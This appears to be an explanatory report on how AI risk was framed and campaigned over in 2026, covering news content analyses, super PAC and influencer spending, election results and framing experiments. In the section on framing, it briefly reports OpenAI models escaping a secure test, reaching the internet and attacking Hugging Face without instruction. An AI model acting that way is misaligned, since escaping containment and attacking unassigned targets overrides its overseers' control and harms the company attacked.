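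If a few donors support many groups that all warn of the same risk, the public may mistake one judgement for hundreds of independent ones, even if nobody has lied. However, the source of the money does not show whether the warnings are correct. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against" a risk. He added that most people worry about immediate harms such as cheating, bias and job losses, which the billionaires do not talk about. Open Philanthropy, the largest of the donors, replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view that AI poses unprecedented risks.

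In September 2026, Sacks went further and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). He and his co-hosts on the podcast "All-In" also suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) linked to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. There was some planning, since the Wall Street Journal had its interview ready before Coxon posted, but people also plan publicity for things they believe. If the warnings were a hoax, the people giving them should be more alarmed in public than in private, but Coxon reported that lab executives were more alarmed in private.

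Despite the hoax frame, Trump signed the accord on internal controls and audits fifteen days after the posts. Basu nevertheless reports that people inside the labs fear warnings about catastrophic risk will come to sound like opposition to Trump.

### One incident in three frames

The three invented summaries below use only true statements about the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face and its background.

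- **Loss of control:** OpenAI's models escaped from a secure test, reached the internet and worked together to attack a company that nobody had told them to attack. The head of alignment at Anthropic says that his company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.
- **Race with China:** American models have shown that they can break into another company's systems. China's minister of state security has singled out two American models for their hacking abilities and calls AI the main battleground of technological competition.
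- **Industry hype:** OpenAI, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has announced that its unreleased models are powerful enough to escape from a secure test. Investors may pay more for a company whose technology seems that powerful.

Someone who read only the first summary might want a slowdown. The second makes more investment seem urgent, and the third encourages doubt that the danger is real. Each omits a fact that weakens its conclusion. The first omits that OpenAI paused some evaluations and added monitoring after the incident, which makes the loss of control look less complete. The second omits that the models were not under anyone's control when they attacked, so building more of them might not make a country safer. The third omits that the attack affected a real company, so the danger existed outside OpenAI's announcement.

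### What content analyses find

Researchers use content analysis to find out which frames are most common, sorting large numbers of texts by their content. They increasingly use language models for the sorting and check a sample by hand.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models stated the moral of each article in a sentence and a few keywords. In North America, the morals more often involved risk, scepticism, greed and bias, and less often progress, development and cooperation.

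This could mean that North American journalists are unusually worried about AI, or that they write more negatively about everything. The second group of articles helps distinguish these explanations.

| Region | Negative articles about AI | Negative articles about other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

These estimates from a statistical model suggest that North American news is negative in general, and that it covers AI slightly more favorably than other subjects. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral. After the researchers adjusted for how negative the articles were, the gap fell to 5.0 points.

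The adjustment may have removed too much. A warning about AI usually makes an article sound negative, so comparing only equally negative articles hides part of the difference the researchers wanted to explain. The comparison with other subjects does not have this problem. "Caution" was a broad category that included ethics and regulation, so it is a poor measure of how often journalists wrote about extinction.

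The results suggest other possible explanations for the polling gap that Sacks blamed on donors. If American news is more negative about most subjects, Americans may be gloomier about AI for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. Censorship in China could also make both news coverage and poll answers there more favourable. Piper and Pearman did not measure public opinion, so their results can't confirm either explanation.

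Allaham and colleagues studied coverage of AI's harms in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to identify 12,385 articles that described negative effects and to sort those effects into seven risk categories. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 37.3 per cent of the American articles and 44.6 per cent of the South African ones. Safety failures, which include dangerous capabilities, appeared in 20.0 per cent of the American articles. These figures fit Adelstein's point better than they fit the idea that donors worried about extinction had bought the debate.

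The researchers also divided 7,893 American articles by the political leaning of the outlet. An article could appear in more than one category.

| Category of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental harms | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

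Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets used the word "discrimination" for different things, so these figures may not mean that right-leaning outlets cared more about it. Right-leaning outlets reported that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of colour. Counting topics can therefore miss a disagreement about who the victims are.

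In coverage of safety failures, left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about unreliable systems with weak guardrails, while right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and loss of control. Two years later, a Republican president called such fears a hoax. However, the sample included only about 460 articles from right-leaning outlets and excluded paywalled articles.

Anthis and colleagues collected the most material, with 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1,391,195 posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. A program grouped words that appear in similar contexts, and the researchers labelled each group. The "Existential Risk" group included "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out". Such groups show what people talk about, but they do not identify a cause or a remedy, so they are not frames in Entman's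 full sense.

Drawing on interviews with professionals, Anthis and colleagues describe three debates: whether AI's abilities come from human design or emerge from data and computing power, whether AI is a tool or more like a colleague, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. When the professionals discussed moral questions, they tended to stress either benefits or risks and seldom weighed one against the other. The researchers found these volunteers through LinkedIn, so other people in the field may think differently.

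The same article explains how a warning can backfire when people shorten it. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" easily becomes "superintelligence is coming", which may encourage investors. Sam Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The study did not measure how often warnings backfire in this way.

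Research of this kind is still rare. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI, only 3.2 per cent of which analysed news media. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, was almost absent from the empirical studies. The three content analyses stop in 2024, so they cannot show which frame was most common in September 2026.

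### The comparison with nuclear power

Sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied a similar debate over a much longer period. *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989) examined American television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 to the aftermath of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. In the early decades, journalists presented nuclear power almost entirely as progress, and a partial meltdown at a reactor near Detroit in 1966 attracted little coverage.

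By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, opponents of nuclear power had made other frames familiar, including that people had created something they could no longer control and that companies put profit before safety. Supporters argued that nuclear power would free the country from foreign oil. These frames closely resemble those of loss of control, corporate recklessness and the race with China in the AI debate, but Gamson and Modigliani did not find a hoax frame among the seven they identified.

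The two accidents suggest that an event gets more attention when journalists already have a frame that fits it. But Three Mile Island was also a more public emergency, so frames may explain only part of the difference. For AI, films such as *The Terminator* made a frame of machines escaping control available long before any lab reported an escape.

### Whether some frames are better than others

Every account of AI leaves something out, because nobody can report everything. Even a report that gives equal space to benefits and risks reflects a decision that they deserve equal space. On this view, people who complain that their opponents are "framing" an issue are objecting to omissions of a kind they also make.

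Some selections of facts are better guides than others to what will happen. After a Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian trapped under it, the company truthfully stressed that a human driver had hit the pedestrian first. A regulator who relied on that account would have blamed the driver and left the taxi's software alone, and the next time someone was trapped under a taxi, it might have dragged them too. An account that included the dragging identified a cause that Cruise could fix.

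The frames of AI risk also lead to different predictions:

- If loss of control is the main problem, models should keep attacking targets that nobody assigned to them as they become more capable, even when labs set up their tests correctly.
- If the problem is corporate recklessness, labs under close outside inspection should have fewer incidents.
- If the warnings are mostly hype, outside evaluators should find that models can do less than the companies say.
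- If the panic is manufactured, lab employees should express less fear in anonymous surveys than in public.
- If the race with China matters most, a slowdown in the United States should let Chinese labs catch up or take the lead.

More than one of these predictions could come true, because a company can be careless, exaggerate its products and still build something dangerous. The outside access that Amodei promised would help test the predictions about hype and recklessness, but evidence alone cannot settle the moral part of a frame. Two people who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent may still disagree about whether faster medical research is worth that risk.

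## Paid and organised campaigns about AI risk

David Sacks thinks somebody orchestrated the alarm about AI, and some of his opponents think the industry orchestrated the reply. Both sides spent money. Two networks of political committees, one funded largely by OpenAI's president and investors and the other by Anthropic, opposed each other in the November 2026 US elections. An agency offered lifestyle influencers thousands of dollars a video to talk about China and AI. But many people also argued about AI that year without being paid or told what to say.

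### What makes something a campaign

A campaign has four marks:

- **A shared aim**, such as electing candidates who oppose state AI laws.
- **Funding**, which pays for staff, advertising or speakers.
- **Coordination**, meaning that the people involved divide up the work or agree on timing.
- **Planned messages**, which somebody chooses before the speakers deliver them.

Spontaneous agreement can look much like a paid or organised campaign from outside. Evan Hubinger and several colleagues backed Jacob Coxon soon after he resigned, but there is no public evidence that anyone paid them or planned their replies. People who share an opinion and read the same news often post similar things on the same day.

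Astroturfing, or fake grassroots activity, is campaigning that hides its organiser and presents paid or directed speakers as ordinary people acting on their own. An influencer who presents a paid script as her own opinion is taking part in astroturfing even if the script is accurate and she agrees with it, whereas a television ad that names the committee behind it is not astroturfing even if it is misleading.

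US law makes some of this money easier to trace than the rest. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates, must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but non-profit "social welfare" organisations do not have to. If a non-profit gives money to a super PAC, the filing names the non-profit but not its donors, which is one way undisclosed funding reaches elections.

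### Money against stricter regulation

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. The Washington Post, in its own words rather than the group's, described a more ambitious goal, "to quash a philosophical debate" about AI overpowering humanity (quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*).

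In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) reports for the investigative group Bellingcat that FEC filings show $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, puts the total raised at more than $140 million. Both figures can be right because Koltai's covers only those donors. Brockman later withdrew $25 million after pressure from tech workers, and it is unclear whether either figure still includes that money.

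Leading the Future passes most of its money to other super PACs. It had paid out roughly $52 million by the time Koltai wrote, including $20 million to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which addresses Republicans. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) traces the strategy to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Fairshake built up a very large fund, attacked candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked, and supported friendly candidates in both parties.

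Leading the Future's donors are public, but some of its spending is harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke FEC disclosure rules, but the allegation is unproven. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

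The network also has a non-profit arm, Build American AI. In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4, working from a Build American AI brief, offered TikTok and Instagram influencers $5,000 per video, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article based on Taylor Lorenz's reporting for WIRED. In the sample scripts, influencers were to warn that China was stealing American jobs, and one script ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency wanted creators with "left-of-center" audiences, particularly women who post about family and lifestyle. These audiences might well distrust the same message from a venture capital firm.

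The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) calls the campaign deceptive and unethical. This press release is itself campaign material, since the group lobbies against large technology companies, but its main complaint, that viewers did not know who was paying, is based on WIRED's reporting.

### Influencer posts traced to one firm

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably received money to promote articles about AI, most of which were favourable to the industry. Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, campaigns on the conduct of AI companies and so has an interest in embarrassing them, but readers can check the links themselves instead of trusting it.

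Each influencer posted a shortened link to the promoted article. The link first passed through mycreator.studio, which recorded a code for the influencer and the campaign. Many readers then landed on a page with the tag "urban_legend" in its web address. Urban Legend is a marketing firm that pays influencers for results such as clicks or sign-ups. Links from an older Urban Legend domain, which WIRED identified in 2022, also passed through mycreator.studio.

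More than 8,000 posts used the system, mostly on subjects other than AI. At least two dozen campaigns concerned AI. Their most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that selling Nvidia's chips to China was good for America. Most of the posts were not labelled as advertising.

Some of the promoted articles also appear to have been advertisements. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted articles as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertising written to look like editorials, published an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and somebody created the first tracking link to it within two and a half hours of its publication.

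This is strong evidence that one firm organised the posts, but much weaker evidence of who hired it. One influencer labelled a post as an ad and named Build American AI. The connection to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks that does not disclose its donors, is less direct. Part of the evidence is that influencers promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy adviser, but another client could have paid for that. Model Republic gives no figure for what Innovation Council Action spent. Urban Legend declined to comment.

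Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI. If the other posts were paid advertising, the posts promoting these three probably were too, so at least one client on the safety side may have used the same undisclosed method. Urban Legend seems to work for whoever hires it, including clients who disagree with one another.

### Money for safeguards

Public First Action is a non-profit that calls for AI safety rules and works against Leading the Future. Anthropic has given it $40 million. Koltai's review of the filings shows that Public First Action passed $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC that backs Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans, and $1 million to Public First PAC, which backs both. Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. In July 2026, Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to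 build support for safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

Sledge reports that Anthropic gave its money on condition that nobody spend it on elections. If the condition covers the full $40 million, the $24.3 million that Public First Action gave to super PACs must have come from other donors, whom the group does not have to name. The condition may also achieve less than it seems to, because when a donor pays for a group's staff and research, the group can spend more of its unrestricted money on elections.

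The public knows more about who funds Leading the Future than about who funds its main opponent. Anthropic did announce its donations to the latter, so voters can take the company's commercial interests into account.

Guardrails Alliance, a much smaller super PAC that organises tech workers, planned to spend $1.2 million, less than 1 per cent of what Leading the Future had raised, on digital and streaming ads against three candidates Leading the Future supported: the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and the Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez in California. Its organising may have mattered more than its ads. Curi credits the group with an important part in rallying tech workers, whose pressure preceded Brockman's withdrawal of $25 million, about 20 times the group's advertising budget. She does not report that the group caused the withdrawal.

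Supporters of safeguards also campaign against Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the statement's main charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want AI development to go faster. They agreed on little besides Anthropic, but the statement looks like a campaign because it had an organiser, a planned text and a well-chosen date, just as Anthropic was selling shares to the public. It also doesn't fit the theory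 that everyone who warns about AI is working for Anthropic's benefit.

| | Against stricter regulation | For safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Main known funders | Greg and Anna Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Sums | Leading the Future raised over $140 million, including $125 million from those funders | Public First Action received $40 million from Anthropic; Guardrails Alliance planned $1.2 million of general-election ads |
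| Messages about AI | One national rulebook, the race with China, "woke" AI companies | Safety rules, outside checks, distrust of industry money |
| Messengers | Super PACs for each party, lifestyle influencers, right-wing accounts on X | Super PACs for each party, tech workers, scientists who sign statements |
| Disclosure | Super PAC donors are public, but most of the influencer posts had no label | Super PAC filings are public, but Public First Action need not name its donors |

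### AI campaign ads that do not mention AI

Koltai used Google's public archive of political ads to examine more than 300 online video ad campaigns for or against candidates. She used FEC filings to trace each super PAC's money back to its network. The ads often did not mention AI.

Leading the Future funded two groups that took opposite views of Trump. In Utah, Think Big told voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's opponents did the same in Texas, where Jobs and Democracy ran ads supporting the Democrat Colin Allred and Defending Our Values ran ads supporting the Republican Carlos De La Cruz.

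All these ads may have described their candidates accurately. The networks wanted legislators who would vote their way on AI, and chose whatever message seemed likely to get them elected. Polls show that voters in both parties distrust AI, which gives Leading the Future a good reason to avoid the subject. Public First Action has less reason to avoid it, yet the super PACs it funds also ran ads that didn't mention AI. Its strategists may have thought that voters cared more about Trump.

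A voter who saw only the McAdams ad learned nothing about AI, so the ad could not have changed that voter's view of AI risk. If McAdams won, his victory would not show that Utah voters wanted light regulation. Viewers also could not tell from the names at the end of the ads, such as "Think Big" and "Jobs and Democracy", that the groups had an interest in AI. Koltai's sample covers online video, so television and postal advertising could have a different mix of subjects. Counting campaigns also gives an ad seen by a few thousand people the same weight as one seen by millions.

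### Ten thousand posts against AI safety advocates

After Coxon's resignation, many accounts on X began attacking AI safety groups. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, another Model Republic investigation, Johnston (2026) examined whether this was sincere scepticism or a coordinated campaign. Using AI-assisted keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left" and that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. The posts also targeted METR, a group that tests AI models, perhaps because Amodei's essay had proposed letting outside evaluators into the labs.

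All nine lines of attack existed before 8 September, but Johnston found that each rose sharply afterwards. He reports that the most active accounts included people connected with Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the "All-In" podcast and the White House. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

The timing is poor evidence of coordination. Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay were the biggest AI news of the year, so independent critics would also have posted more in those weeks. Johnston himself found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties, including Mike Adams, the founder of Natural News, and Jim Stewartson, a left-wing commentator who thinks the fears are industry hype. If such critics became more active on the same days as the industry's allies, the news could explain the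 timing without a shared plan.

His method of choosing accounts creates another problem. He searched for posts that attacked safety advocates, then studied the accounts that wrote them most often. People who work in politics and public relations post a lot, so they would stand out in such a sample even if they had written only a small part of the backlash. A random sample of all critical posts would give a better estimate of the industry's share.

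Johnston's evidence supports the more limited conclusion that people with a financial or political interest in avoiding regulation were prominent in the backlash. Proving coordination would require evidence such as the tracking links in the Urban Legend case, payments, shared instructions, or unusual phrases that several accounts used before any public source did. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups also work to spread warnings about AI, and that powerful interest groups on any side deserve scepticism.

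The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the opposite accusation a month later. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, and describes a network of political committees, charities, research groups and advocates. The same test applies here. Shared donors and friendships make coordination easier, but people in a network can also reach the same view because they read and discuss the same arguments. Advocacy groups are also not being secretive when they try to win support for a policy they openly favour.

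### The claim that a publicity firm arranged Coxon's warning

Well before anyone named a publicity firm, some critics thought Coxon's resignation was staged. On 15 September, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that it was part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". He wrote that Coxon had belonged to an organised group worried about AI before joining OpenAI or Anthropic, but that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt.

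On 24 September, the technology publication Pirate Wires reported claims by unnamed sources that DEY., a publicity firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking interviews for former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. One source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of stopping the development of superintelligence, at times that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. Pirate Wires' summary on X survives in a copy that SmokingJoe (2026) posted on the Free Republic forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*.

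RedState, a conservative website, took up the story the next day under the headline *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). The headline suggested documentary proof, but Pirate Wires' summary had cited only unnamed sources.

According to Pirate Wires, Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any third-party organisation. The summary includes no response from him or DEY. to the new claims. Johnston, writing on 25 September, answered the broader charge that AI safety is a paid influence operation by arguing that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". That is a fair complaint about double standards, but it does not settle whether DEY. worked with Coxon.

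The allegation could mean several things:

- DEY. may have started handling interview requests after the thread had spread. Many people in Coxon's position would want such help, and his denial could have been true when he made it.
- DEY. may have helped to plan the announcement. The advance bookings for Soares would support this, although Soares or someone else who knew Coxon's plans could also have told the firm about them.
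- DEY. or one of its clients may have written Coxon's message or paid him to resign. Nothing in Pirate Wires' summary supports this.

Dated emails or a contract could show which account is right. If Coxon denied having help he already had, that would be a good reason to trust him less, particularly about private conversations nobody else can check. But some of his claims don't depend on his word. As Stanciuc reported at the time, Hubinger backed him under his own name.

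Whether someone promoted a message is a separate question from whether it is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how far the first should affect the second:

odds after = odds before × P(promotion | true) / P(promotion | false)

The odds are those of the message being true rather than false. The fraction is the share of true messages of this kind that people hire publicity firms to promote, divided by the share of false ones. If both shares are 60 per cent, the fraction is 1 and learning that a firm was hired should not change the odds. Suppose instead that people hire firms for 60 per cent of false warnings and 40 per cent of true ones, because false warnings need more help. Someone who had thought a warning 50 per cent likely to be true should then lower that to 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that even a considerable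 difference in how often people hire publicity firms changes the probability only moderately.

The same reasoning applies to the other side. Influencers can truthfully say that China is competing with the United States in AI, even if they are paid $5,000 to say it. Payment matters more when the audience relies on the speaker's independence.

### Whether the money won elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. Koltai puts spending on political advertising for the midterms at more than $11 billion, so the AI groups accounted for less than 1 per cent of it.

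Their largest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Sledge finds that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, or 42 per cent of their spending on primaries. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

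Leading the Future's main target, Bores, lost, although the group spent only about half as much as its opponents. But the winner, Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the group may have gained little in policy. The result is not enough to tell whether the ads made a difference, because nobody knows how Bores would have done without either side's money.

Spending fell before the general election. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and about $10 million by the end, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A group that backs candidates in safe seats can point to many winners, but those candidates would almost certainly have won without its support.

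The groups did badly in close races. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side in those 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning side. AI groups spent $79 million of the two industries' $250 million total, so White's results may better describe the cryptocurrency groups.

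Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, including those backed by the side that favours safeguards. These losses do not prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because Democrats won control of Congress that night, which would explain losses on both sides of the AI debate. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) thinks that opposition to data centres helped the Democrats in important races. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, which is more direct evidence of their views on data centres, though not on AI risk in general.

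Experiments can separate the effect of a campaign from those of the candidate and the national mood. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters, chosen at random, and not others. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most of the experiments tested visits, phone calls and post, and few tested television or online ads, so the result is less certain for the kind of ads AI groups bought.

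*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, describes 59 survey experiments that tested 49 ads, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign, on about 34,000 people. On average, an ad changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Attack ads and positive ads had similarly small effects, as did ads from candidates and from outside groups.

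A small effect can decide a very close race. Suppose 300,000 people vote, half of them see an ad, and the ad moves 0.7 per cent of those viewers from one candidate to the other. Those 1,050 people would change the margin by 2,100 votes, enough to reverse a result of 50.3 to 49.7 per cent but not one of 51 to 49. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the researchers asked people soon after they watched the ad, and the other side usually advertises too.

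Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party and often know little about the choices. By that reasoning, the AI groups were more likely to influence the Bores race than the South Carolina one, and spending heavily in primaries and lightly afterwards made more sense than their record of defeats suggests. Sledge reports that campaign finance and industry observers instead attribute the drop in spending to the groups realising how unpopular AI had become.

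In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If the Washington Post was right that Leading the Future wanted to quash the debate about dangerous AI, its largest campaign may have encouraged that debate instead. Bores thinks the money drew more attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny. He had a reason to look for something good in his defeat, but the more than $20 million spent on one House primary gave reporters a reason to write about his AI law.

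## What experiments show about framing and public opinion

Unlike election results, survey experiments can show whether a particular frame changes people's minds about AI, at least just after they read a text, because researchers randomly assign who reads which version. The main experiments on AI mostly find small or moderate changes of opinion. They were conducted before July 2026, when the public learned that AI models had broken into other organisations' systems.

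### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Many critics say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings distract individual readers.

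Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May one 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

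Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June.

There was no clear evidence in June that the headlines also distracted people from present harms. Distraction should have lowered ratings of those harms, but their perceived likelihood rose by 0.07 points on a ten-point scale and their perceived impact by 0.11, both too little to distinguish from no change. The published p-values imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood and −0.2 to +0.4 for impact, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but a fall of half a point is very unlikely.

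The May experiment gives the critics some support, since extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points. However, Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and 69 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce three or four false positives even if headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance (adjusted p = 0.051), and it did not reappear in June. The drop may also not have been caused by distraction, because someone who has just read about extinction may rate a deepfake as less significant by comparison and still worry about deepfakes as much as before.

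In their results, Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their title. In the June experiment, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

### The premises of the distraction argument

The effect on readers is only part of what the critics have in mind. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

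1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - Hype and investment in AI increase.
   - Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm that AI does today.
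3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with the harm that AI does today.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments bear on premise 2, which is most plausible if attention is limited, so that more attention to extinction leaves less for everything else. They found little sign of this trade-off in readers' worries. They did not test premise 1, because none of its four effects concerns the worries of ordinary readers. Legislators' time may be different, because a committee cannot spend the same afternoon on both superintelligence and facial recognition. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

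Swoboda and colleagues consider the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the risks. California's Governor Newsom signed laws against deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047, the bill aimed at the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that some distraction is possible, because a remedy for present harms, such as removing biased data, might do nothing about existential risk.

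One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so he has an interest in the answer. Their evidence is also mostly examples. California's deepfake laws show that legislators did not forget about present harms, but nobody knows how many more such laws they would have passed if they had heard less about extinction. Researchers could begin to find out whether attention shifted by counting hearings and research grants on each kind of harm before and after September 2026.

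### Human-like language and alarming articles

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether human-like descriptions of AI change readers' opinions. The experiment ran between January and May 2026 with 815 Americans, 718 of whom read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Half the versions used human-like language. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while those given the plainer version read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

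Participants answered questions before and after reading. The 13 outcomes included who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of AI, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues reported the results as Bayes factors:

Bayes factor = P(results | wording has no effect) / P(results | wording has an effect)

A factor of 5 means that the results were five times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. The evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other, which was whether AI would become as good as human teachers. A writer may still want to avoid "think" for accuracy, but reading the word in a single sitting does not seem to change people's opinions much.

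A German study had a different result. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, 862 people read a news-style article about AI, and machine-like wording increased their trust in it, as did stressing progress instead of risk. Hou and colleagues did not ask about trust, so both results could be right.

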